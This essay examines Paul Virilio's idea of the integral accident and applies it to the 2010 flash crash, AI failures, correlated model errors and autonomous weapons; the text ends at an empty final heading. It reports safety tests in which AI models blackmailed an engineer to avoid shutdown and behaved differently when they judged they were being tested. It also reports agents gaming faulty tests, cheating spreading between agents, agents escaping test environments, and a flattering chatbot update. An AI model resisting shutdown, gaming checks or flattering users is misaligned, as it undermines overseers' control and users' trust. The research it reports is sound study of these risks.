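# Paul Virilio's integral accident in the debate on AI catastrophe

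## What did Virilio mean by the integral accident?

Paul Virilio (1932–2018) was a French urbanist and theorist of technology. He directed the École Spéciale d'Architecture in Paris for three decades and wrote more than twenty books, many of them about speed as a source of political and military power. He called this study dromology, from *dromos*, the Greek word for a race. Kellner, in *Virilio, War, and Technology*, describes it as the study of how innovations in speed influence social and political life. The integral accident is Virilio's term for a failure that spreads everywhere at once, or sets off a chain of further failures, because the systems involved are connected and nearly instant. Cubitt (2020), in *Virilio and Total Thought*, places it at the core of the later writing. Since Virilio's death, a few scholars and commentators have applied the term to AI, algorithms and autonomous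 weapons, while others have borrowed only his views on speed. How well these uses work depends on what Virilio was claiming, which takes some reconstruction because he preferred aphorisms to definitions.

### From the shipwreck to the planet

Virilio's best-known aphorism is "The invention of the boat was the invention of shipwrecks" (Virilio, 2008), from *Pure War*, a book of conversations first published in 1983. He extended the list in *The Museum of Accidents*, an April 1986 essay for the French magazine *Art Press*, adding that derailments came with the locomotive, crashes with the aeroplane, pile-ups with the car and electrocution with electricity. Each of these is a specific accident, a kind of failure that did not exist until a technology made it possible.

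They are also local accidents. A derailed train wrecks itself and perhaps a station, and trains in other countries keep running. Virilio thought that this had changed. He never laid his reasoning out in steps, but his essays and interviews supply enough to do it for him:

1. Every technology has its specific accident.
2. Speed and connection widen the area that an accident can reach.
3. The fastest networks now cover the whole planet.
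4. So an accident can now happen to the whole planet.

Virilio tended to treat speed and connection as one thing, but they affect accidents differently. "The faster you go, the more risks you take," he told Dumoucel in *Paul Virilio*, a 2010 interview for *Vice*, in which he recalled driving his Jaguar at more than 200 kilometres an hour. That remark concerns the risk to the driver, not how far an accident spreads. A jet flies at perhaps twenty times the speed of a ship, yet an air crash reaches no farther than a shipwreck. Accidents spread farther when systems are connected, because a fault travels only where something carries it. Speed determines how much time people have to break the connection.

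Virilio came closest to this distinction when he talked about bombs. He credited Einstein with a list of three: the atomic, information and demographic bombs. By 2010 he wanted to replace the demographic bomb with a genetic one. In *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, a conversation with Armitage about the 1999 war, he said that the atomic bomb, which destroys a place, had "provoked a specific accident", whereas the information bomb "gives rise to the integral and globally constituted accident". By the information bomb he meant the new information and communications technologies, both as weapons and as the systems ordinary life depends on. He compared the result to what stock exchanges call systemic risk, the danger that one failure brings down the institutions tied to it. His example was the Asian financial crisis, which he blamed on automated trading programmes, though most economists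 would start their explanation with fixed exchange rates and short-term foreign debt.

The genetic bomb is an odd fit among these examples. Virilio feared that genetic engineering would divide humankind into natural people and artificial, superior ones. That might well be a catastrophe, but it would take generations to spread and would not travel through a network.

Virilio's use of the term "integral accident" also changed. In the conversation about Kosovo, it names a future event to which the Asian crisis and the war were only "the prelude". His second essay titled *The Museum of Accidents* (Virilio, 2006), written for the catalogue of a 2002 exhibition, still places it in the future. The essay warns of an accident "on a planetary scale" that would incorporate "a whole host of incidents and disasters in a chain reaction". By October 2008, Virilio was applying the term to a current event.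 In a *Le Monde* interview, which Armitage (2008) circulated in English as *Paul Virilio on the Financial Crisis*, he called that autumn's stock market crash the perfect integral accident. Two years later he was using the plural, and told Dumoucel that he called such events integral "because they trigger other accidents".

A chain reaction differs from a simultaneous failure because its events happen in order and over time. Virilio told *Le Monde* that Chernobyl had opened the era of global accidents, but it is not a clear case of either. One reactor failed, and he stressed how long the consequences would last. A reviewer of his late book *The Great Accelerator* complained in Times Higher Education that his terms "often lack any real definition", which is a fair criticism of "integral accident".

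### Possible, or certain?

Virilio's idea of the integral accident depends on his claim that each technology has its accident. This could mean that an accident is always possible, as building ships makes shipwrecks possible, or, more strongly, that an accident will certainly happen. Virilio's wording suggests the stronger reading. In *Pure War* he says that every technology "programs a specific accident", in the 1986 essay he calls the accident "unusual and yet inevitable", and he told *Le Monde* that the major accidents of recent decades were not contingent.

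Virilio's term draws on Aristotle's distinction between a substance, which is what a thing is in itself, and an accident, which is something it could have been without. In *Algorithmic Catastrophe*, Yuk Hui points out that Aristotle's word for accident has two meanings, a predicate of a substance and a contingent event, and that Virilio found the two fully joined in the technological catastrophe. Virilio reverses the usual view that the railway is the real thing and the collision is bad luck. Nobody can have a railway without the possibility of collisions, so that possibility belongs to what a railway is. In *Pure War* he goes further and says that the accident is now becoming necessary and the substance contingent.

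This shifts from one meaning to the other. It may well be a necessary truth about railways that they *can* have collisions, but it does not follow that any collision is necessary. Glass is necessarily fragile, yet no particular window has to break. Virilio also did not hold this position consistently. In 1986 he wrote of a "symmetry" between substance and accident, but in 2010 he gave Dumoucel a plainly Aristotelian account, in which the mountain is the substance, the earthquake is the accident, and accidents are "relative and contingent".

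Simple probability supports the certainty of accidents better than Virilio's own argument does. Suppose each voyage carries a small, independent chance *p* of shipwreck. The chance of at least one wreck in *n* voyages is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100,000, the chance of a wreck is 63 percent over 100,000 voyages and more than 99 percent over 500,000. This shows, without any metaphysics, that an accident is almost certain with technologies that people use constantly. But *p* changes over time, as Virilio knew. He liked to describe how railway engineers responded to a series of collisions with the block system, which admits one train at a time to a stretch of track.

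The same arithmetic gives much weaker support to the claim that an integral accident will happen. There is one planet, and only a handful of networks span it, so nobody has half a million independent trials to count. Small weekly failures in a network don't show whether it can fail everywhere. Even if it can, Virilio would have to explain why the safeguards that slow or contain failures must eventually give way, but he doesn't. When interviewers pressed him, he usually fell back on claiming only that catastrophe was possible. "I do not believe in the unavoidability of the worst possible," he told *Le Monde*, and he told Dumoucel that an end to humanity, which others discuss as existential risk, was "possible, but not certain".

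On the weaker reading, the argument shows that a planetary accident is possible, provided that faults can spread wherever the traffic goes. This conclusion is not trivial, because for most of history such an accident was impossible. The loss of a Venetian galley, for example, could not have stopped a ship in the Pacific.

### Exhibiting the accident

Virilio proposed exhibiting accidents. He wrote the 1986 essay for the opening of the science museum at La Villette in Paris, weeks after the space shuttle Challenger had exploded on live television. He complained that science museums display machines that work and hide the breakdowns. He wanted a museum that would do for the public what simulators already did for engineers: "Exposing the accident in order not to be exposed to it". His purpose was partly practical, since people who have seen the unusual react better when it happens and are less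 prone to routine confidence. He blamed NASA for such confidence and called its estimate of the risks derisory. Aristotle had held that there can be no science of accidents, but Virilio thought that simulation had proved this wrong.

Virilio got his exhibition sixteen years later. *Ce qui arrive* ("What happens") ran at the Fondation Cartier in Paris from 29 November 2002 to 30 March 2003, with hundreds of photographs, films, webcam images and video installations of earthquakes, air crashes, the Oklahoma City bombing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the catalogue he called the permanent museum a "laboratory of cataclysms" and wanted it built at once. In 2008 he still described it as something he would like to see some day.

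The plan has a problem that Virilio partly saw. He ends the 1986 essay by remarking that the museum of accidents already exists and is television. In the catalogue, he accuses television of blinding its viewers by endlessly repeating disasters, a "censorship by illumination". If so, a museum would have to do more than show accidents; it would have to show them in a way that teaches. He asks for careful analysis, and in 1986 for computer simulations that follow a breakdown as it unfolds, but he gives no example of what a visitor might learn.

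Virilio told Dumoucel that he agreed with Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that a species able to destroy itself needs a new ethics, one that takes responsibility for the distant effects of its technology. But he said he rejected the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should guard against serious harms before they are proven. He called it a mask for the propaganda of progress because it lets a project go ahead with "extra measures of caution" when the real question is who is responsible for the project at all. The distinction is a good one, but Virilio names no body that should bear the responsibility "at the highest level" and no test for when it should refuse a project. He was not asking anyone to give up machines, and said he had never wanted to go back to the past.

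### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Steve Matthewman's *Accidentology* uses the 2010 US stock market crash to assess the worth of Virilio's theory. It treats the crash as a harbinger of the integral accident, a small early instance of an accident that everyone would feel at once.

Two weeks later, Mary Schapiro gave the official figures to a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010). She chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. At 2:42 in the afternoon, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was already down 3.9 percent amid worry about Greek debt. It lost another 573 points in the next five minutes, leaving it 9.16 percent below the previous day's close, then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. It finished the day down 3.20 percent. Some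 individual shares swung more sharply. Procter & Gamble fell about 36 percent, and one share that opened above $40 traded at a penny before closing above $40 again.

Schapiro was still offering hypotheses about the cause, but machines clearly played a part. The fall in share prices closely followed a fall in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. Professional traders watch the two together and sell shares when the future drops, expecting share prices to follow. Much of this trading was automatic, and an order in one stock could "ricochet to other markets" and set off algorithmic trades in other stocks within milliseconds. Automated stop-loss orders, which sell once a price falls past a set point, may have added to the decline. Some firms that normally stood ready to buy withdrew, possibly because their risk models rated the market as too dangerous. With the real buyers gone,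 sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", offers to buy at about a cent, which firms post to satisfy a rule and don't expect anyone to accept.

Human intent was also involved. The futures regulator, the CFTC (2015), charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini and alleged that this had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. A year later the CFTC reported that he had admitted the allegations in its complaint and pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. This fits Virilio's long-held view that accident and attack were becoming hard to tell apart.

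Matthewman credits Virilio with drawing attention to the accidents that threaten highly connected societies, but criticizes his method and focus. In Matthewman's view, Virilio prefers suggestion to qualification and so avoids empirical detail. He also focuses on the political economy of speed without a political economy of wealth, so he produces grand theory about "general conditions that do not exist" and overlooks how the economic system itself regularly produces crises.

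The criticism of Virilio's evidence is easy to support. In the 2002 catalogue, he quotes a newspaper report of figures from the reinsurer Swiss Re, which attributed 70 percent of the damage from large catastrophes to man-made disasters. He introduces the conclusion with "Proof, if proof were needed". A single percentage from a survey that counts explosions and fires along with terrorism is not evidence about speed.

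Virilio can be partly defended on wealth. In the conversation about Kosovo he asked for a political economy of speed as well as one of wealth, and in 2008 he traced the crash to subprime mortgages and named the hundreds of thousands who would lose their homes as its victims. But in the same interview he dismissed analysis in terms of profit as reductionist, because the economy of wealth "has become an economy of speed". The flash crash supports Matthewman here. Some of the high-frequency firms that could have kept buying had no legal duty to do so, and the firms that left may have acted within the rules. The exchanges later cancelled trades in 326 securities, but only those at least 60 percent away from the earlier market price, so anyone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss. Who was free to leave and who bore the loss depended on law and money, not on the speed of the machines.

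The crash of 6 May 2010, which reversed within minutes, supports Virilio on reach and speed. A disturbance spread from futures to shares to funds faster than any person could have followed, along connections that traders had built for profit. But it was far from universal. Funds that track bonds mostly avoided severe falls, and prices recovered through the same fast connections. Virilio also tends to write as if a faster accident must be a worse one, but the 2008 crash, which he called perfect, grew out of years of bad lending, took months to unfold, and did vastly more harm than the twenty-minute crash of 2010.

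## Do the failures of AI and algorithms fit his idea?

The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash followed rules that people had written. AI systems learn much of their behaviour from data, and several writers have asked whether Virilio's idea covers their failures too. Shahnaz Bashir, who studies AI-generated media at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, makes the largest claims. Bashir's *How a French philosopher's warnings about speed and power* appeared in The Conversation in November 2026, and Fortune reprinted it as *A dead French philosopher who lived through World War II* (2026). Bashir takes three ideas from Virilio: every new technology brings a new kind of accident, speed takes away the time to think, and globally connected systems can fail everywhere at once. Bashir thinks these ideas explain the present moment in AI "better than anything written since".

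Only the claim about failing everywhere at once describes the integral accident, and it does not follow from the other two. AI could produce dozens of new kinds of accident without any of them spreading beyond one road or one office, and most of the published examples look local in this way.

### New accidents, mostly local

Böhlen (2021), in *Classification, Slippage, Failure and Discovery*, uses only Virilio's claim about inventions and accidents, and illustrates it with two cases. In one, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, and US investigators found that its software had kept changing its classification of the woman between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Cars have killed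 pedestrians since the nineteenth century, but the cause here was new, since human drivers don't hit people because they are unsure how to classify them.

In the other, less dramatic case, image software rejected an Asian man's passport photograph because it judged his eyes to be closed. A clerk would make this mistake at only one counter, but the program makes it at every counter that uses it, for everyone whose eyes it misreads. This makes it a correlated failure as well as a specific accident, though a slow one, because the rejections occur only as people apply.

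Böhlen is more interested in what failures can teach. He trained an image classifier on photographs from one grocery store in western New York and tried it on two others, where it did badly on canned goods. He found that a store with poorer customers stocked large, uniform cans, while one with richer customers stocked small ones. The failure would suit Virilio's museum of accidents because it revealed a link between the customers' wealth and the goods on the shelves.

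In *Inventing the Shipwreck*, published in Real Life, Zachary Loeb, a historian of the year 2000 computer problem, applies Virilio's claim about inventions and his distinction between local and general accidents to AI and online platforms. The accidents he suggests include an AI system refusing someone a loan, misinformation, algorithmic discrimination and surveillance capitalism, the business of making money from data about people's behaviour. Loeb admits that computers have no single equivalent of the plane crash. His list also stretches the concept of an accident. A wrongly refused loan may be a malfunction, but surveillance capitalism is a business doing what its owners want. If a technology's "accident" includes its intended operation, the word covers every harm the technology does, and the comparison with shipwrecks no longer holds.

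The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021, which prompts Loeb's essay, comes closer to a general accident. Configuration changes to the company's main routers took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for about six hours. Some users merely enjoyed the company's embarrassment, while others lost a service they depended on. But the fault had nothing to do with AI, and it lay within one company.

The year 2000 problem is more instructive. Programs around the world stored years as two digits, so many unconnected computers might have failed on the same night for the same reason. Loeb points out that people now remember the scare as something of a joke because governments and engineers managed it successfully. They could prevent that correlated failure because they knew its cause and date years ahead, but nobody knows the cause and date of a future AI failure.

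Lars Pinkwart focuses less on how accidents happen than on what companies do with them. His 2024 essay in Umbau, *Resilient Models. Training on Volatility*, draws on Virilio's remark that people come to expect the unexpected once it happens often enough, and on Yuk Hui's argument that failure is now part of how algorithmic systems run. Tesla, for instance, trains its driving software on footage of rare events and near-accidents from its customers' cars. Pinkwart objects that an accident then no longer leads anyone to question the system, because engineers adjust a parameter and leave the rest unchanged. This seems too harsh on learning from near misses, which has made railways and airlines much safer. But Tesla's cars differ from Virilio's trains and ships in that a correction learned from one car goes out to the whole fleet, and a mistake would too.

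### The blackmail test

Bashir's Fortune article opens with a boom in AI "accidents". Its first example is a safety test in which an AI agent blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The engineer was part of a fictional scenario, in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant with access to a company's email. Some emails implied that another AI system would soon replace the model, and others that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately left the model few ways to avoid being replaced apart from blackmail, and it often threatened to reveal the affair.

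In June 2025 Anthropic published a similar experiment on sixteen models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. In one variation, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

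This is hard to count as an accident in Virilio's sense. The researchers chose the circumstances and removed most of the alternatives, so the high rates are a poor guide to how often a model would do this in actual use. The experiment is closer to the simulators Virilio admired, in which engineers safely stage a breakdown to prevent a real one.

Virilio's stock examples of derailments and crashes also offer little help with a machine that works well towards the wrong end. A wrecked ship no longer works as a ship, but the model in the test was working properly when it read the emails, drew the right inferences and wrote a plausible threat. The problem was what the model was trying to achieve, which makes this a case of misaligned AI.

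Some of Bashir's other examples are crimes in which people use AI agents to extort money or break into banks. These count as accidents only if one blurs the line between attack and accident, as Virilio did. A better example is the escape of models from test environments into organisations' real systems. These escapes happened outside the staged setting, and they are a specific accident of AI agents. So far they have also been local.

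### Separate models, the same mistakes

Bashir's claim about failure everywhere at once concerns connected systems, but AI models may fail alike even when they are not connected. Researchers have measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. They did not compare their findings with Virilio's idea themselves.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the answers matched 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the answers matched 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. Models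 from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Research from 2026 supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Fifteen models voting together scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one of them had the right answer. In the trading experiments of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Buying from several suppliers may therefore give less protection than it seems to, a point *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across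 Language Models* (2026) also makes.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Spiro concludes that the three amount to a single oracle with noise. But this correlation does not show that the models share a bias, because Spiro measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If two people independently picked a number between 40 and 60 percent as the chance of heads for each toss of a coin, their errors would correlate at about 0.99 (the variance of the outcome, 0.25, divided by the variance of the error, 0.253), because both would be far too low on every head and far too high on every tail.

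*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the wider difficulty that models that all succeed on easy questions and all fail on hard ones will agree more often than a simple calculation of chance predicts, even if nothing links them. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only shared failures. But a good multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong answer, and people who have never met choose it too. Accurate models make few mistakes, probably on the trickiest questions, including some where the answer key is wrong. Whatever the reason, a hospital that uses one model to check another has no protection when both make the same error.

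Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With twenty firms, around 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches, so not all of the rejections were mistakes. For an applicant whom every firm wrongly rejects, the failure happens everywhere at once, but the firms carry on as usual.

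Two AI models could make the same mistake without high speed or a network between them, because they had learned from much the same text. In Virilio's argument, faults travel along connections, so it doesn't account for this. Models with a shared weakness would still fail together only if the same difficult input reached them at about the same time, as a false report might during a market panic.

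### Contagion and faulty updates

Errors can also pass from one AI system to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could report the fault or break the rules by writing code to fool the test. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 percent did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

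Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each to see how far cheating would spread. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

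The cheating spread by contagion, which takes time and follows a path, so someone can interrupt it, unlike a failure that strikes everywhere at once. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. The agents in these networks also ran on a single model. Cheating might have spread less in a network of mixed models, since in a smaller experiment Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

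Another of Vaid's results looks more like a simultaneous failure. In the first round of the team experiments, before agents had any teammate's work to copy, 33 percent of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their shared instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents who received that sentence and worked alone, with no contact with one another, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 whose instructions left it out.

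A similar but far larger failure, which did not involve AI, began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty configuration file. Windows computers that loaded the file crashed, then crashed again on restarting. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, the file had disabled 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and technicians spent days repairing computers by hand.

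The CrowdStrike outage came closer to Virilio's integral accident than any AI failure has. It struck many countries at once and caused further failures in businesses whose own software was working. Speed contributed, much as Virilio would have expected. Security companies send out updates quickly because attackers move quickly, and CrowdStrike released this one to its customers all at the same time instead of trying it on a few first. But less than 1 percent of Windows machines failed, and China, where few businesses use CrowdStrike, was largely unaffected.

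AI companies can spread a fault in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, so the fault spread widely almost at once, though most of them probably came to no harm. A comparable fault in a model that banks and hospitals relied on daily would be much closer to what Bashir describes.

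### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more precise account of why some technologies produce accidents by their nature in *Normal Accidents* (1984), published a year after *Pure War*. The book grew out of his study of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand in time. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way a system works, however careful its staff, and not because they are frequent.

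Perrow named two properties that make what he called "normal accidents" likely. A system has complex interactions when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. It has tight coupling when one step follows quickly and unavoidably from another, leaving no slack to stop the process. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely affects another. Virilio's claim that every technology has its accident applies equally to all three, whereas Perrow gives a reason to worry most about the nuclear plant.

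Perrow did not write about these AI cases, but his properties of complex interaction and tight coupling help to distinguish them. The passport check is loosely coupled, since the applicant can complain and an official can look at his eyes. The self-driving car had only seconds to respond. Agents that build on one another's code interact in complex ways, and the coupling tightens if nobody reviews the work between steps. Perrow's idea of tight coupling already covers much of Bashir's point about speed and the time to think.

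Critics have complained that Perrow's two properties are hard to measure. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control also found complex, tightly coupled organisations that ran for years with very few serious accidents. Such evidence can count against Perrow's theory, but it is hard to see what could count against Virilio's aphorism about ships and shipwrecks.

Perrow's theory is less useful for explaining the most widespread failures. It explains how different faults combine within one system, but the CrowdStrike outage needed only one faulty file and millions of machines that ran the same software. Language models can give the same wrong answer without being coupled at all. Virilio made the reach of an accident his main subject, but Perrow addressed it too in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), which warned about the dangers of concentration, including the world's dependence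 on Microsoft's software. Perrow also gave governments a test for refusing a technology, which Virilio never did. Perrow weighed a technology's potential for catastrophe against the cost of doing without it, and concluded that nuclear power should be abandoned.

Anyone can ask Virilio's question, what the shipwreck of a new technology would be, before the technology has a record of accidents. Perrow's chart is harder to use that early, because an analyst has to know how a system's parts interact, and the inner workings of large neural networks are poorly understood even by their makers. In Loeb's essay, Virilio's question leads to a long list of possible accidents, with no way of telling which to prevent first.

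## What does the idea explain about autonomous weapons and AI in war?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Few such weapons existed when Virilio and Armitage discussed the Kosovo war of 1999, but Virilio already thought that automation was changing what war is. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called war the continuation of politics by other means, and Virilio predicted that the integral accident, with its worldwide reach, would soon replace war in that role.

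The prediction is hard to interpret because politics is deliberate and accidents are not. Perhaps Virilio meant that states would attack the systems that ordinary life depends on and then lose control of the damage. His examples from Kosovo were the graphite bombs that cut off Serbia's electricity and the loss of its satellite television service, but the damage from both stayed in the region. The NotPetya attack of June 2017, which he did not discuss, fits this reading better. Russian military intelligence hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it paralysed ports, drug factories and offices around the world, including some in Russia. The White House put the cost at about $10 billion. Much of the damage outside Ukraine was accidental, though the attack did not use AI.

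Virilio also believed that people were ceasing to make the decisions in war. He told Armitage that the tragedy of war no longer passed through "a human being with moral responsibilities", and that software now decided a war's fate, as Caesar or Napoleon once had. His example was FalconView, which he credited to Microsoft and linked to the destruction of bridges in Kosovo. In fact, FalconView came from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, and it displayed maps for mission planners but did not choose the bridges. Allied governments argued over which targets to bomb, and French objections helped keep bridges in Belgrade off the list.

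Another of Virilio's examples, the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, also counts against him, because the automated weapons carried out a human mistake. The satellite-guided bombs hit the building that the planners had chosen, killing three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and its databases still placed the embassy at an old address.

### From short warnings to "flash wars"

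Virilio had made a better case for the loss of human control in *Speed and Politics* (1977). By his figures, the superpowers still had fifteen minutes' warning of a missile attack in 1962, but Soviet missiles in Cuba would have cut the American warning to thirty seconds, too little time for a president to consult anyone. As weapons get faster, the time to decide shrinks until only a machine can respond.

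Automated air defence has already produced its own specific accident, though a local one. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. A British board of inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

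The last step of the argument requires machines on both sides. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026), an essay by the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, describes this step without mentioning Virilio. In its scenario, one country's AI estimates a 70 percent chance of an enemy attack and moves forces into a defensive position. The enemy's AI classifies the movement as preparation for an attack and responds, which seems to confirm the first estimate. The two systems could escalate before any diplomat picked up a phone, although neither government had planned to attack.

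Whether such an exchange keeps escalating depends on how strongly each side reacts, as the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson showed with his models of arms races. Suppose one side raises its alert level by 10 points, and each side then answers with 0.8 times the other's last increase. The increases run 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total approaches 50. If each side answers with 1.2 times the last increase, they run 10, 12, 14.4 and keep growing. Running the exchange a thousand times faster changes neither result, but it removes the hours in which somebody might notice a false alarm and order a milder response.

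Stock markets guard against this by pausing trading. In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second automatic pause in trading of E-mini futures helped stop the fall. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, has pointed out that no one has the authority to call a similar pause in war. Enemies can still agree on some limits beforehand. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No known war has begun in the way Marwala describes, so this last step remains a forecast.

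Marwala recommends "deliberate friction", including limits on how quickly military models may update themselves without human oversight. He also describes a trade-off in where the AI runs. People can audit and correct AI on central servers, though it responds more slowly. AI inside a missile keeps working when the enemy jams its signals, but nobody can correct its errors in flight. This complicates Virilio's view of networks, because the connections he feared would spread a fault can also let a commander stop it. An isolated missile that malfunctions causes a local accident, although thousands of missiles with the same software could suffer a correlated failure. A flash war between two drone fleets on a border might also stay local. It would become an integral accident only if alliances, shared networks or nuclear forces carried it further.

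### Speed without the accident

Writers on military AI who draw on Virilio mostly use his ideas about speed. *The decomposition of autonomy* (Crogan, 2014), an unpublished talk on drones, mentions him once, to praise the "critical speed" with which he responded to new technology. Crogan's later essay, *Visions of Swarming Robots*, does not name Virilio and relies on another French philosopher of technology, Bernard Stiegler.

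Crogan's later essay is still a useful comparison. It criticizes *The Coming Swarm* (2014), a report in which Scharre urged the US military to let large groups of robots manoeuvre on their own while people supervised. Scharre also warned that such machines might start "flash wars", and wanted people to keep the most critical decisions. Crogan asks how the supervisors could make those decisions in time if events were moving faster than they could understand. He also identifies a loss that Virilio's argument about speed does not cover. Soldiers learn from experience how to tell a fighter from a bystander, and fewer people will acquire that skill if robots do most of the fighting, even if the robots are slow.

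Mark Lacy, a British scholar of international relations, has written a book about Virilio's relevance to security. In *Paul Virilio (1932 – 2018)*, an obituary published by Verso Books, Lacy connected AI and robotics with the future accidents that Virilio wanted people to study. He makes less of this connection in his later work. In *Theorising Future Conflict*, Lacy (2024) draws on Virilio along with other thinkers. He calls the chapter on AI in war "The Great Accelerator?", a reference to speed that adds a question mark to the title of one of Virilio's last books.

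*The future of control/The control of the future* (Lacy, 2024), an article about the world in 2074, mentions Virilio only in passing and doesn't use his theory of speed or the integral accident. But it describes something close to an integral accident. Lacy warns that an accident in space could damage the satellites that armed forces and nuclear deterrence depend on. One collision could affect many countries at once, and a government that suddenly lost its early-warning satellites might think it was under attack. The term "integral accident" would suit this case better than it suits most drones.

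Andy Owen, a former British intelligence officer, draws more directly on Virilio in *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter* (2026), which argues for slowing the race to develop AI. He takes from Virilio the view that power belongs to whoever can move fastest from finding a target to destroying it, and that military demand for speed then reshapes civilian life. He also outlines Virilio's three revolutions of speed: in transport, in telecommunications and, still to come, in tiny machines that feed information directly into the body. In arguing for slowing down, he says that every new technology brings its own dangers, a version of Virilio's claim about inventions, and that nobody can yet predict the dangers of AI.

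If the fastest side wins, a country that slows down alone risks defeat, so Owen's advice works only if rivals slow down too. But the fastest side often doesn't win. Virilio himself told Armitage that automated war was "terribly weak" against terrorism, because a bomber can walk away. The United States could strike anywhere in Afghanistan within minutes or hours, but still lost the war after twenty years.

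### Twenty seconds in Gaza

A well-documented case of AI-assisted targeting comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, early in the war, it had marked 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each person before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

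If the officers' account is right, the case partly fits Virilio's argument. The machine produced so many targets that human judgement became a formality, much as Bashir says that speed takes away the time to think. But the officers said the hurry came from their superiors, who constantly pressed for more targets, rather than from an enemy weapon. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them, whereas many of the men on Lavender's list were at home with their families when the bombs fell. The superiors could have allowed an hour for each decision and accepted a shorter list.

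"Accident" is also the wrong word for much of what the officers described. They said the army had checked a sample and found that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Those wrongly listed included police officers and civil defence workers whose patterns of communication resembled those of militants, an error the same software could repeat across Gaza. Each mistake might count as an accident, but the army knew roughly how many to expect. The officers also said that the rules early in the war permitted killing fifteen or twenty civilians for every junior militant, so a bomb that killed relatives and neighbours within that limit had worked as its users intended.

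### Who is responsible?

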